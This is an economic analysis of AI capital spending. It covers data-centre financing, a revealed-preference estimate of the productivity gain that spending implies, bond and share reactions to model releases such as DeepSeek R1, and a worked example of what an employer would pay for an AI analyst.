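These elasticities are illustrations, not estimates. The supply of transformers or fast memory might be near the top of the table over one year and nearer the bottom over five, after manufacturers have built new factories. In the meantime, much of the extra money becomes profit for suppliers, and other buyers pay more too. The data company GlobalData warns that the cost of memory, servers and energy could raise the price of consumer electronics, Gibson reports.

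Delays also increase the capital the companies need. At 6% interest, an unfinished $10 billion data centre costs $600 million a year before it earns anything, and any chips already bought age while they wait for power. Second Order by TKN reports that Amazon's cloud business says it has sold all its capacity into 2028. It identifies the main obstacle as financing the period between signing a contract and handing over the data centre. According to ServerNews, Oracle may have to start paying for a delayed data centre in New Mexico before it is built.

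If somebody demonstrated general AI tomorrow, much of the new money would at first bid up the price of scarce equipment. The demonstration might do more good further up the supply chain, where turbine and memory makers have good reason not to build new factories if they doubt the boom will last. Convincing evidence of lasting demand could persuade them to build.

### Ordinary methods, unusual scale

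By one measure, data-centre spending by the largest technology companies is already a larger share of US GDP than telecommunications spending was in the 1990s boom, but the Federal Reserve says only that data-centre investment may soon outpace that boom.

Most of the financing methods are familiar, since railways, airlines and telephone companies have long used bonds, leases and loans from suppliers. A lender to Amazon or Alphabet can expect repayment from online shopping or search advertising even if AI earns very little. But the commitments have grown unusually quickly, and an unusually large share of the matching orders comes from two loss-making customers.

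Technology companies still finance their data centres as ordinary investment. They borrow against their existing businesses and their customers' orders, and rating agencies judge them by whether revenue arrives on time.

The companies have used those methods to raise spending to nearly $1 trillion a year without a demonstration, but they would struggle to raise it much further in the same way. If lenders let their debt rise from $770 billion to three times their current cash flow, they could borrow about $1.2 trillion more, enough for little more than one year of spending at the 2027 rate. To spend $3 trillion a year, they would need about $2.4 trillion a year beyond their current cash flow, roughly three times the rate at which all companies issued debt for advanced computing in 2026.

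## What that spending implies about companies' expectations

Companies that plan to spend about $1 trillion a year presumably expect to earn it back. In a June 2026 paper, Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Jonathan Wachter, who works at the investment firm Point72, ask how much more productive AI would have to become for that expectation to be reasonable. They use *revealed preference*, which means inferring what people believe from what they do with their money. They conclude that the AI sector would have to become about 2.7 times as productive.

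### The condition on the last dollar

The model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. The AI sector's yearly output is

*Y* = *z*^(2/3) × *K*^(1/3)

where *K* is its capital, such as data centres and chips, and *z* is its productivity. If *z* stays the same, doubling the capital raises output by only 26%, so each extra dollar of capital earns less than the one before. Very occasionally *z* jumps. The sector then has too little capital for its new productivity, and companies rush to build more.

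They stop when the last dollar just earns its required return. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors want 15% a year after inflation and that AI capital loses 25% of its value a year. The last dollar must therefore bring in 40 cents a year:

(1/3) × (*z* / *K*)^(2/3) = 0.15 + 0.25

What the last dollar of capital earns depends only on the ratio of productivity, *z*, to capital, *K*. If productivity rises by some factor, companies have to expand their capital by the same factor before the last dollar earns 40 cents again. An economist who sees how much capital has grown can therefore infer how much productivity must have grown.

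### From $2,452 billion to a factor of 2.7

The five largest spenders invested $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced the 25% that wore out, they had $620 billion of capital. Wachter and Wachter treat all the spending from 2024 to 2027, $2,452 billion including estimates for the last two years, as a response to one jump that happened before 2024. If the jump multiplied productivity by *x*, and companies caught up in the first year, then

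2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (*x* − 1) + 3 × 0.25*x*)

The 0.25 replaces worn-out capital in the first year, *x* − 1 is the expansion, and the last term maintains the larger stock for three more years. Solving for *x* gives

*x* = (2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.69

Companies spend $155 billion on the first year's replacements, $1,250 billion on later replacements and $1,047 billion on expansion, so more than half the money goes to maintaining capacity.

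The capital stock ends up at about $1.67 trillion. At 40 cents per dollar, it must earn about $670 billion a year before depreciation, which is $420 billion more than the original stock earned. Under the payback condition in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, revenue must be higher still, because it also has to cover electricity, cooling, staff and maintenance. The target doesn't look absurd, since large cloud companies' yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have already risen by $323 billion since late 2024, though that increase includes earnings from advertising and online shopping.

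The factor of 2.7 applies only to the AI sector. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026), Jessica Wachter says the annual effect on the whole economy would be about as large as that of the 1990s IT boom. She says the companies' earnings would have to rise by roughly the same factor as their productivity by 2030, which she considers rare for such large companies but not unprecedented.

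National statistics don't show the gain yet. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity probably has older causes. This is only weak evidence against the estimate, because when a technology has uses throughout the economy, heavy investment typically comes before measurable productivity gains (Federal Reserve, 2026).

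The model also assumes that AI companies collect the whole gain, so the 2.7 measures the value they can sell rather than what their systems can do. If competition passed half the gain on to buyers, AI would have to improve by more than 2.7 times to justify the same spending.

### Two coin flips

Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance that productivity jumps by the same factor again in 2029, and a separate 50% chance that it does so in 2030. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty about whether a jump will happen. They use it for only two years because the present value of AI companies would become infinite if it continued forever. After 2030 the chance falls to 4% a year, a figure they infer from share prices.

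| Further jumps | Probability | AI's share of output | Gain in GDP by 2030 | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ("moderate") | 25% | 8.0% | 5.4% | $441 billion |
| One ("transformative") | 50% | 19.0% | 19.7% | $1,186 billion |
| Two ("singularity") | 25% | 38.7% | 58.2% | $3,192 billion |

The GDP figures follow from the AI sector's starting size, about 3.1% of output. One jump multiplies the sector's size by 2.7, which adds about 5% to GDP. A second jump makes the sector about 7 times its original size, and a third makes it nearly 20 times. These gains come on top of ordinary growth.

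The paper's introduction puts growth in the top scenario at about 40 percentage points, but its abstract gives a range of 5 to 58 points, which matches the detailed results. The 40-point figure may come from confusing growth with AI's share of output, which is 38.7% in that scenario. The date is also optimistic, since the figures assume that capital has fully caught up with productivity, which would take several more years after a jump in 2030.

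Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, calls the scenario with no further jumps the most useful for decisions and treats the other two as tail scenarios. Yet the model gives those two a combined probability of 75%, because it assumes a 50% chance of a jump in each of two years. Being very unsure whether a jump will happen doesn't require putting the chance at 50%. If the chance were 10% in each year, the probability of at least one jump would be only 19%. Wachter and Wachter's *AI transition calculator* provides a spreadsheet for trying other inputs.

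Other economists' forecasts mostly fall towards the lower end. In the middle scenario of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), GDP rises by 8% by 2030, though growth reaches 15% a year in the extreme scenario. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a baseline. Two further jumps would make GDP 50% higher than it would be with none, so growth would exceed 10% a year even if that increase took four years.

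### How much another jump would unlock

A further jump is the closest thing in the model to a demonstration of general AI. Wachter and Wachter calculate that companies would invest $1,715 billion in 2028, before anyone knows the result of the first coin flip. That is about four times what they would need to maintain their existing capital. Companies build early because they couldn't install the capital in time if they waited for the jump.

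If no jump comes in 2029, investment falls to $741 billion. If one does, it rises to $5,758 billion, slightly more than all private fixed investment in the United States today. That assumes companies can build everything they want within a year. If they can close only a third of the gap between actual and desired capital each year, investment after a jump is about $2.4 trillion, still triple the amount in a year without one.

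The size of this response is largely an assumption. When capital adjusts at once, investment with a jump divided by investment without one is

(2.69 − 1 + 0.25) / 0.25 ≈ 7.8

whatever odds companies gave the jump beforehand, provided they give the next one the same odds. The ratio depends only on the size of the jump and the rate of depreciation, and Wachter and Wachter simply assume that the next jump will be as large as the last.

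A jump also does more than a demonstration would, because it immediately raises the AI sector's output by 93% using the chips companies already have. Investors would see revenue as well as proof that the system works, whereas a demonstration could give them a convincing system without any sales. The model also assumes that global investors will supply any amount of money at a 15% return, so it can be used to estimate how much companies would want to invest after a breakthrough, but not whether anyone would lend them the money.

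If AI makes no second jump, spending eventually falls to $441 billion a year, well under half the 2027 estimate. It falls even though the companies were right about the first jump, because they finish catching up to it. In the model, spending would settle near the $1.35 trillion a year that S&P Global Market Intelligence's forecast implies for 2028 to 2030 only if AI made another jump as large as the first.

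Companies also responded to the first jump differently than the model predicts. If companies know what they want to build and are only slow to build it, they should spend most at the start and less each year as they catch up. Spending has instead accelerated every year since 2023. Wachter and Wachter leave the reason to further research but mention manufacturing delays and power supply. Companies may also have become convinced gradually, as each round of spending paid off or each new AI model impressed them.

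### How firm the estimate is

The factor of 2.7 changes a good deal with the inputs. In the table below, the figure for slower depreciation comes from Wachter and Wachter, and the others come from applying their equations to different assumptions.

| Assumption | Productivity factor |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.7 |
| Companies already expect even odds of another jump | 1.9 |
| Required return has fallen from 15% to 10% | 2.2 |
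| AI capital loses 15% of its value a year | 2.2 |
| Spending in 2027 only matches 2026 | 2.4 |
| xAI and smaller cloud companies included | 2.9 |
| Capital builds up year by year, as it actually did | 3.5 |
| Only half of the 2022 spending was on AI | 4.4 |

The 1.9 figure matters most for the argument about demonstrations. Spending can be high because AI is already much more productive, or because companies are preparing for something that hasn't happened yet. We can't tell which from the spending totals. The main estimate assumes that until 2028 nobody expects another jump in productivity, so it attributes all the spending to productivity that already exists. Wachter and Wachter admit this assumption is unrealistic.

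The error from timing goes the other way, because most of the spending comes late in the period and so less of the new capital will have worn out by the end of 2027. Using the yearly figures gives a stock of about $2.2 trillion, 3.5 times the original. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter give a range of 3.4 to 5.0 for this correction.

Wachter and Wachter estimated the 2027 spending figures from contracts, leases and recent growth, because no company had published formal guidance for that year. They put Oracle's spending at $105 billion, but the method they describe, averaging about $68 billion with a range of $85 billion to $95 billion, gives roughly $80 billion. Correcting this would barely change the factor, since an extra $100 billion of spending in 2027 changes it by only 0.09.

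Wachter and Wachter infer the beliefs of five large, profitable companies, but some of those beliefs come from two customers that lose money, OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon's estimate of $285 billion relies partly on OpenAI's promise to use about 2 gigawatts of Amazon's chips and Anthropic's agreement to secure up to 5 gigawatts.

### If the managers are wrong

The method assumes that managers know what they are doing. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending may be a bubble and that customers may not want much more AI, in which case the companies would have invested at a loss and would have to cut back. The slides call the estimate an "upper bound" on the true productivity gain if managers are too optimistic.

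During the conference call, an audience member asked whether there was good reason to think that investments in general earn the returns that would justify them. Jessica Wachter replied that America's largest companies have mostly invested well over the past 20 years, and that companies that invest badly eventually shrink or fail. That is a reasonable defence of their average record, but it is less reassuring about a single investment far larger than any before. The host objected that these companies had grown largely by buying competitors, and that Meta had spent heavily on its virtual-reality "metaverse" with little success. Wachter answered that the scenario with no further jumps already allows for disappointment, and that AI has raised productivity on some software tasks far more than threefold. But even that scenario assumes that the first jump was real. The audience also asked whether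 the companies might be counting on a government rescue, which would let them take risks that the expected returns don't justify. Wachter said a bailout would be "ridiculous", and the model doesn't include the possibility.

Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) says the companies risk bankruptcy if their bet on AI fails. That seems too strong for Alphabet or Microsoft, which could repay a lot of debt with income from their other businesses, though it is more plausible for Oracle.

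Wachter and Wachter also point to America's railways. Railway companies and their successors eventually abandoned about 63% of the track that existed at the 1916 peak, but mostly decades later, when cars and motorways replaced trains. Output per person nearly tripled in the meantime. The comparison supports their view that a building boom can be wasteful and still reflect a real gain. But many railway companies went bankrupt during those years, so the gain often went to people other than the investors.

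### Overbuilding in a race

Companies can also spend too much in total even when each one's plan looks sensible on its own. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 paper by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz on research races in which the winner takes everything. If five companies compete for a market worth $1 trillion, and each believes it has a one in five chance of winning, each will spend up to $200 billion. Together they may spend the full $1 trillion on five versions of the same project. If each instead believes its chance is two in five, they can't all be right, because only one can win, but together they may spend $2 trillion competing for the same $1 trillion market.

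Only the second case makes total spending a misleading measure of value, because anyone who adds up the companies' spending to estimate the size of the market will get twice the true figure. In the first case, the companies waste money by duplicating work, but their total spending still doesn't exceed the value they expect.

AI companies may have further reasons to race. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that leading developers believe whoever builds general AI first will effectively decide humanity's future, and that the advantage of being first raises research spending. A company that believes this might not care much whether the last dollar it spends earns a 15% return.

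Fear of losing existing customers can have a similar effect. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes the risk as two-sided, because companies that build too little may lose users to competitors. Suppose a cloud company would lose $20 billion of yearly earnings unless it spent $40 billion on new data centres. The 40-cent rule requires the project to earn only $16 billion a year, so the company should build. But if its rivals do the same, each company keeps its customers and the industry earns nothing extra. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* warns that such defensive spending can still destroy value.

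A race may also change what companies buy more than how much they spend. Research summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that dividing an industry among more competitors shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

Wachter and Wachter respond to the racing objection by repeating the calculation for each company separately, assuming that the company expects to be the only survivor in 2027 and that its equipment is useful only for its own AI.

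| Company | Spending in 2022 | Spending, 2024–2027 | Productivity factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $64 billion | $700 billion | 2.0 |
| Meta | $31 billion | $441 billion | 2.5 |
| Alphabet | $31 billion | $579 billion | 3.1 |
| Microsoft | $24 billion | $534 billion | 3.6 |
| Oracle | $5 billion | $198 billion | 6.1 |

Even the lowest factor is 2.0, so the high estimate doesn't come from adding the companies together. But this only partly answers the objection. A company that expects its rivals to disappear also expects to gain their customers, which would justify more data centres even if AI didn't improve. Oracle's share of the five companies' spending rises from 3% in 2022 to 8% in 2024–2027, so part of its factor of 6.1 probably reflects a plan to take business from the others.

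### Why companies might be investing too little

By the same reasoning, 2.7 could be an underestimate. Wachter and Wachter suggest that managers may dislike risk, stay too close to what they did last year or prefer a quiet life. Such managers would invest less than the technology justified, so AI's true productivity would be higher than their spending implied. A company with monopoly power would also hold back, because building less lets it charge more. On the call, Jessica Wachter said that the five companies were competing "viciously" and that she saw no clear sign they were holding back, though she noted that she is not a competition economist.

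Some executives expect far more than their industry's spending implies. Dario Amodei has described a future data centre containing millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Wachter and Wachter treat this as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year. They would add $52 trillion to yearly output, about equal to the world's total wages. That is about 22 times what the model's AI sector would produce after 2027. Reaching it would take three more jumps, one more than the top scenario allows. If investment kept pace, companies would eventually spend more than $8 trillion a year.

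## How bond and share prices react to new AI abilities

Bond and share prices reflect the expectations of everyone who trades them, while the spending of five technology companies reflects those of a small number of managers. Prices can also change within minutes of news, so they should be among the first things to move if investors came to believe general AI was close.

Economists have mostly studied US government bonds, because the government should repay them whichever AI company wins. A bond's *yield* is the yearly return from buying it at today's price and keeping it until repayment, so yields fall when prices rise. Some of these bonds, known as TIPS, make payments that rise with consumer prices, so their yields directly measure the real interest rate.

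### Why transformative AI should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the prospect of transformative AI should raise long-term real interest rates whether the AI turns out well or badly. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be far richer in 20 years, and none if they expect AI to kill everyone. When people save less, there is less money to lend, so borrowers have to offer higher rates.

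The simplest version of the argument is the formula behind the interest rates in the section on GATE:

*r* = *d* + *η* × *g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth of consumption per person. Impatience, *d*, includes the chance of dying before the money can be spent, and *η* is how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. With *d* at 1% and *η* at 1, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A 10% yearly chance of extinction would raise *d*, and therefore the interest rate, by about 10 percentage points.

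When Chow and colleagues first published the argument in January 2023, the US 30-year real rate was 1.6%, and real rates in their data had never gone above 5%. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years or bonds were badly mispriced.

The jump to 31% assumes that everybody is certain of the growth and that it starts at once. If investors instead see a one in five chance that growth will rise from 2% to 30% 20 years from now, the same reasoning puts the 30-year rate at about 3.7%, only 0.7 points above its level without AI. With even odds it should be 5.1%, and with certainty 12.3%. A bond payment is worth almost nothing to people who have become 30 times richer, so a one in five chance of that growth lowers the bond's value by about a fifth, much as a one in five chance of default would. Spread over 30 years, that loss changes the yield only modestly. Low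 interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth, but weaker evidence that they think it very unlikely.

The main reply to Chow and colleagues is that AI also makes the future less certain, and people who are unsure of their future income save more. Their paper includes this effect:

*r* = *d* + *η* × *g* − ½ × *η*² × *v*

where *v* is the variance of growth, the square of its typical deviation from the average. Suppose AI raises expected growth by one point but increases the typical deviation from 2 points to 15. With *η* at 1, the extra uncertainty lowers the interest rate by about 1.1 points, which cancels the effect of faster growth.

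Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues accept one version of this objection. If growth consists of new goods that people badly want, people could still value extra money however rich they become, and would keep saving.

### Safe lending and risky shares

Wachter and Wachter calculate how AI would change both the safe interest rate and the extra return that investors require for holding shares. They assume a 4% chance each year of another jump in AI productivity. For investors with a moderate dislike of risk, the results are:

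| | Safe real rate | Extra return on shares |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| AI stays at 8% of the economy | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| AI stays at 19% | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| AI stays at 39% | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| AI becomes the whole economy | 4.2% | 3.5% |

The paper's main result is that the safe rate rises by half a percentage point and the extra return on shares rises by three, but this holds only in the last row. While AI is a small part of the economy, neither changes much. The extra return rises because shares would pay most after an AI boom, when people would already be rich and need the money least.

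In that last row, investors require about 7.7% a year from shares, compared with 4% without AI. A demonstration could therefore raise the profits investors expect and make them value each future dollar of profit less. Shares have historically earned far more than 0.4% above safe bonds, so the levels in the table are unrealistic and the changes are more informative.

Chow and colleagues consider share prices a poor guide to AI expectations for a similar reason. Ignoring risk, a company whose profits grow at the same rate as the economy is worth its yearly profit divided by *r* − *g*. With *η* at 1, *r* − *g* equals *d* at any growth rate, so faster growth doesn't change the company's value. With *η* at 1.45 and *d* at 1%, raising growth from 2% to 4% lowers its value from 53 times its yearly profit to 36 times. A company's shares gain from AI only if its profits grow faster than the economy.

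### Bond yields around model releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) tested whether bond investors react to AI progress. The latest version of the paper covers 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released an important model. They measured yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after, and used a regression to separate the effects of releases that came close together. They then repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years to see how often yields would have moved as much by chance.

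Bond yields fell, contrary to what the simple argument predicts. Some fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the models were released, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to them.

The evidence is only suggestive. Movements this large also occurred around random dates about 4% of the time over the 15 days either side, after allowing for the number of different bonds, and 13% of the time over the full 30 days either side.

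The result is stronger for releases that looked like good news about AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi checked whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later around each release. Yields fell clearly after the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, but didn't change significantly after the 13 where it moved later. Even around those 13, forecasters on average became slightly more confident that human-level AI would arrive by 2040, so the releases weren't really bad news.

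Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares clearly reacted to either kind of release. Nvidia's shares rose enormously over those years, but not noticeably more around model releases than at other times. If each impressive model had persuaded investors to put much more money into AI, the effect should have been easy to see in Nvidia's share price.

### Why good news might lower yields

Taken literally, the simple formula implies that investors became more pessimistic about growth. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release would have lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or 1.5 points over all 30 releases. Alternatively, each release could have reduced the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. This can't be the whole explanation, because extreme outcomes would make ordinary and inflation-protected bonds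 equally worthless, yet their relative prices also changed. Andrews and Farboodi find these estimates surprisingly large and discuss several alternatives.

AI could lower bond yields by making shareholders richer and other people poorer. If the people who buy safe bonds expect to lose income, they save more, and yields fall even though the economy grows faster. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), the economist Caleb Maresca found that expecting transformative AI could push interest rates up well before any breakthrough, but in a 2026 model, Maresca found that AI could lower them.

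The economist Ricardo Caballero offers an explanation that is more encouraging for AI companies. If most of the gains go to wealthy households, which save a large part of any extra money, savings rise and interest rates fall. Lower rates then help sustain high share prices and further investment in AI. On this account, good news about AI would increase the capital available for it.

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, think yields fall because faster growth would improve the government's finances. Tax revenue rises with the economy, while most spending doesn't. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt and lower yields by about 0.7 points. In their figures for 17 releases, the 10-year yield fell by 0.066 points over three days, which only about 0.01 points of extra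 growth a year would explain. However, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against a US government default, and that price should have fallen if bondholders felt safer.

Economists can read much the same fall in bond yields as a sign of slower growth, faster growth or a shift of income towards the rich. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, but rose around releases of open ones, which anybody can download and run. This would make sense if investors expect open models to spread the gains widely and closed models to concentrate them. If so, bond investors care about who captures the gains as well as what the models can do.

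### Interest rates have risen anyway

The American 10-year real yield had reached 2.91% by 2 December 2026 (EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026), up from 1.6% at the end of 2022. In August the government sold 30-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest in nearly 25 years (Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026).

The rise in real yields since 2023 is consistent with the interest-rate argument, but there are plenty of other explanations for it. In past data, Chow and colleagues found that a real yield of 1.6% went with growth of about 2.6% a year over the next decade. Extending their line to a yield of 2.91% gives growth of about 4% a year, if the whole rise is treated as a forecast of growth.

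Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, studied the rise in the *natural rate*, the short-term real interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances passed. Their four estimates rose by about one percentage point from their lows in 2020 or 2021. Most of that rise came between 2021 and 2023, much of it before ChatGPT appeared. In the three-day periods around 26 AI releases, the estimates fell by a combined 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise, and central bank meetings explained none of it. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle. Their method would miss gradual changes in investors' views of AI between releases.

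The ordinary 10-year yield rose again in 2026, from about 4.3% early in the year to a peak of 5.34%, its highest since 2002. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the increase was in real yields rather than expected inflation. *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026) reports that strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mainly because it leads investors to expect faster growth. A fifth of the rise from 4.3% to 5.34% is about 0.2 percentage points. ING considers inflation and government deficits more important.

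Others emphasise different causes:

- Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links high real borrowing costs across major economies to bond sales by both AI companies and governments.
- Tipswatch blames the inflation caused by the war in Iran, as well as heavy borrowing.
- The housing economist Tom Lawler cites three models in which investors mainly expect higher short-term interest rates (EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise*, 2026).
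- Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, blames the American budget deficit.

These explanations overlap, since investors might expect higher short-term rates because of AI, deficits or the war. A small test came in early November 2026, when AI shares fell sharply as investors worried about tighter rules for data centres. If AI building had been pushing up long-term yields, those yields should have fallen too, but Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, found almost no change. One week is little evidence, but it fits ING's view that AI explains only a minority of the rise in yields.

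The present level is also unremarkable by the simple formula, which gives 2.9% when growth is 1.9% a year. Bond investors do not appear confident that growth will soon explode, though the earlier calculation shows they could still see a fair chance of it.

### DeepSeek and the value of hardware

Some companies' share prices have reacted to AI news much more than the bond market has. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that could compete with OpenAI's best public models on many reasoning tasks. DeepSeek had said that the final training run of the model underlying R1 cost less than $6 million. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any company.

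Investors seem to have reasoned that if good AI needed fewer chips, companies would buy fewer of them. Shares in power companies that hoped to supply data centres also fell steeply. Apple, Meta and the software company Salesforce, which buy computing power and might benefit from cheaper AI, rose that day.

The timing is odd, because DeepSeek had published its main technical claims days or weeks earlier. The main change over the weekend was that more people were paying attention, as DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in the United States. Nvidia's shares regained about 9% the next day, leaving them about 10% below their starting point.

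The feared drop in chip sales did not happen. The five largest American spenders raised their capital expenditure from $226 billion in 2024 to $381 billion in 2025. Cheaper AI can increase total spending on computing if usage grows enough to outweigh the lower price.

The episode also shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of one release. The 10-year yield fell by about 0.1 points on 27 January, as investors moved money from shares to bonds. Andrews and Farboodi's list includes model releases by Google on 30 January and OpenAI on 31 January, so that fall counts towards the average for both. When Andrews and Farboodi leave out any three dates, their results for good-news releases keep the same direction but sometimes lose statistical significance.

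### Software shares in early 2026

A year later, investors sold shares in companies whose products AI might replace. On 30 January 2026 Anthropic released additions to Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work, that could handle tasks such as reviewing contracts. On 3 February shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases, fell about 16%, and those of LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, fell nearly 20%. Shares in other software and data companies also fell.

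AI wasn't the only cause. Software shares had already been falling, and on 29 January Microsoft had lost about 10% after its results made investors worry about slower cloud growth and heavy spending. Later in February, the research firm Citrini published an essay describing a scenario in which AI causes mass unemployment among office workers and then a financial crisis. Shares in several of the companies it mentioned fell on the next trading day, but President Trump had also announced new tariffs that weekend. The essay contained no new evidence of what AI could do. Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) calls it "famous but flawed".

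The fall on 3 February is closer to a market reaction to general AI than a reaction to a test score would be, because investors were responding to a product that did paid work. The visible result was a loss, but Anthropic was a private company, so any gain in its value did not show up on the stock market that day. Thomson Reuters' shareholders also lost more than they would have if investors had thought the company could add the new AI to its own products and charge for it.

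Such losses can reduce the supply of capital for AI. Private credit funds, which finance many data centres, have also lent heavily to software companies. If a fund has $10 billion of software loans and a tenth of them become worthless, it has $1 billion less to lend. A demonstration that convinced investors to buy AI shares could also weaken the lenders that AI companies depend on.

### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

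AI produced its most impressive scientific results yet in the autumn of 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in the theory of computation, along with hundreds of other results. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

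Bond yields fell after both OpenAI's release and the Riemann proof, but it isn't clear that the mathematics caused the falls. The 10-year yield was still above 5.3% at one point in the week after OpenAI's release, then dropped to 5.1% (Clark Center Forum's *What is Driving Up Yields?*, 2026). It was 5.12% four days before the Riemann proof and had fallen to 4.85% by 28 November (24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.85% as Buyers Chase Duration*, 2026). By early December it was back at 5.07%.

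*Bond Buyers Are Pulling the 10-Year Treasury Yield Lower* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve was preparing to raise short-term interest rates in the same weeks. Yields were also volatile before the proof. The 10-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.91% between 6 and 13 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin*, 2026), which is as large as the later fall in the ordinary yield. In such a market, two events are too few to detect a real effect of 0.1 points, the size Andrews and Farboodi found.

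AI shares fell at least twice that autumn for reasons unrelated to mathematics, first when OpenAI's revenue turned out to be lower than reported and then over the rules for data centres. A proof shows that AI can do extremely difficult reasoning, but it gives investors little information about who will pay for that ability or which company will keep the profit.

### How markets might react to an accepted demonstration

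If most investors accepted that a system was a general AI, the reaction would probably depend on whether other companies could copy it:

| | The developer keeps its lead | Rivals can copy the system cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's shares | Rise sharply | Rise briefly, then fall back |
| Chip makers' shares | Rise, unless the system needs far fewer chips | Rise if cheaper AI leads people to use much more of it |
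| Shares in companies whose products it replaces | Fall | Fall |
| Shares in companies that employ many office workers | Change little, because AI costs nearly as much as staff | Rise, unless competition forces them to cut prices |
| Long-term real interest rates | Could fall, if the gains go to people who save most of them | Rise, if most people expect to be much richer |

The overall stock market could move little even if AI changes the share prices of individual companies a lot. Suppose companies that gain from AI are worth $20 trillion and rise by 50%, while all other companies are worth $50 trillion and fall by 15%. The first group gains $10 trillion and the second loses $7.5 trillion, but the market as a whole rises by less than 4%.

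Higher share prices would let AI companies raise more money for the same stake in the business, but only if they sold new shares. Companies that rely on borrowing might be worse off, since every extra percentage point of interest on $1 trillion of debt costs $10 billion a year.

Past reactions are a poor guide to how large these movements would be, because prices respond only to what investors didn't already expect. A small reaction could mean that investors were unimpressed, or that they had long been convinced and had already supplied much of the money.

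## What buyers pay for AI that does paid work

Even if investors are convinced, somebody eventually has to buy the AI. An employer's *willingness to pay* is the highest price it would pay. For an AI worker, that price depends on how much labour the employer saves and what new costs it takes on.

### The most an employer would pay

An employee costs more than their salary, because the employer also pays for taxes, benefits and equipment. An AI system saves some of that money, but people have to check its work, connect it to the company's other software and deal with its mistakes. The most an employer would pay for it in a year is

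*M* = *a* × *C* − (*K* + *E* + *I* + *L*)

where *C* is the full cost of the worker and *a* is the AI's output as a fraction of the worker's. The costs to subtract are checking (*K*), extra errors (*E*), integration (*I*) and liability (*L*). The table works through an example for a financial analyst, and all the figures are assumptions.

| | Per year |
|---|---|
| Full cost of the analyst ($100,000 salary plus $40,000 of other costs) | $140,000 |
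| Value of the AI's work, at 80% of the analyst's output | $112,000 |
| Checking, 5 hours a week for 50 weeks at $70 an hour | −$17,500 |
| Extra errors | −$10,000 |
| Integration, $30,000 spread over three years | −$10,000 |
| Liability insurance | −$4,500 |
| **Most the employer would pay** | **$70,000** |

The wage-bill calculation in the second section assumed that sellers could charge half the wage. In this example, that price would be half of $112,000, or $56,000, which is 80% of the most the employer would pay.

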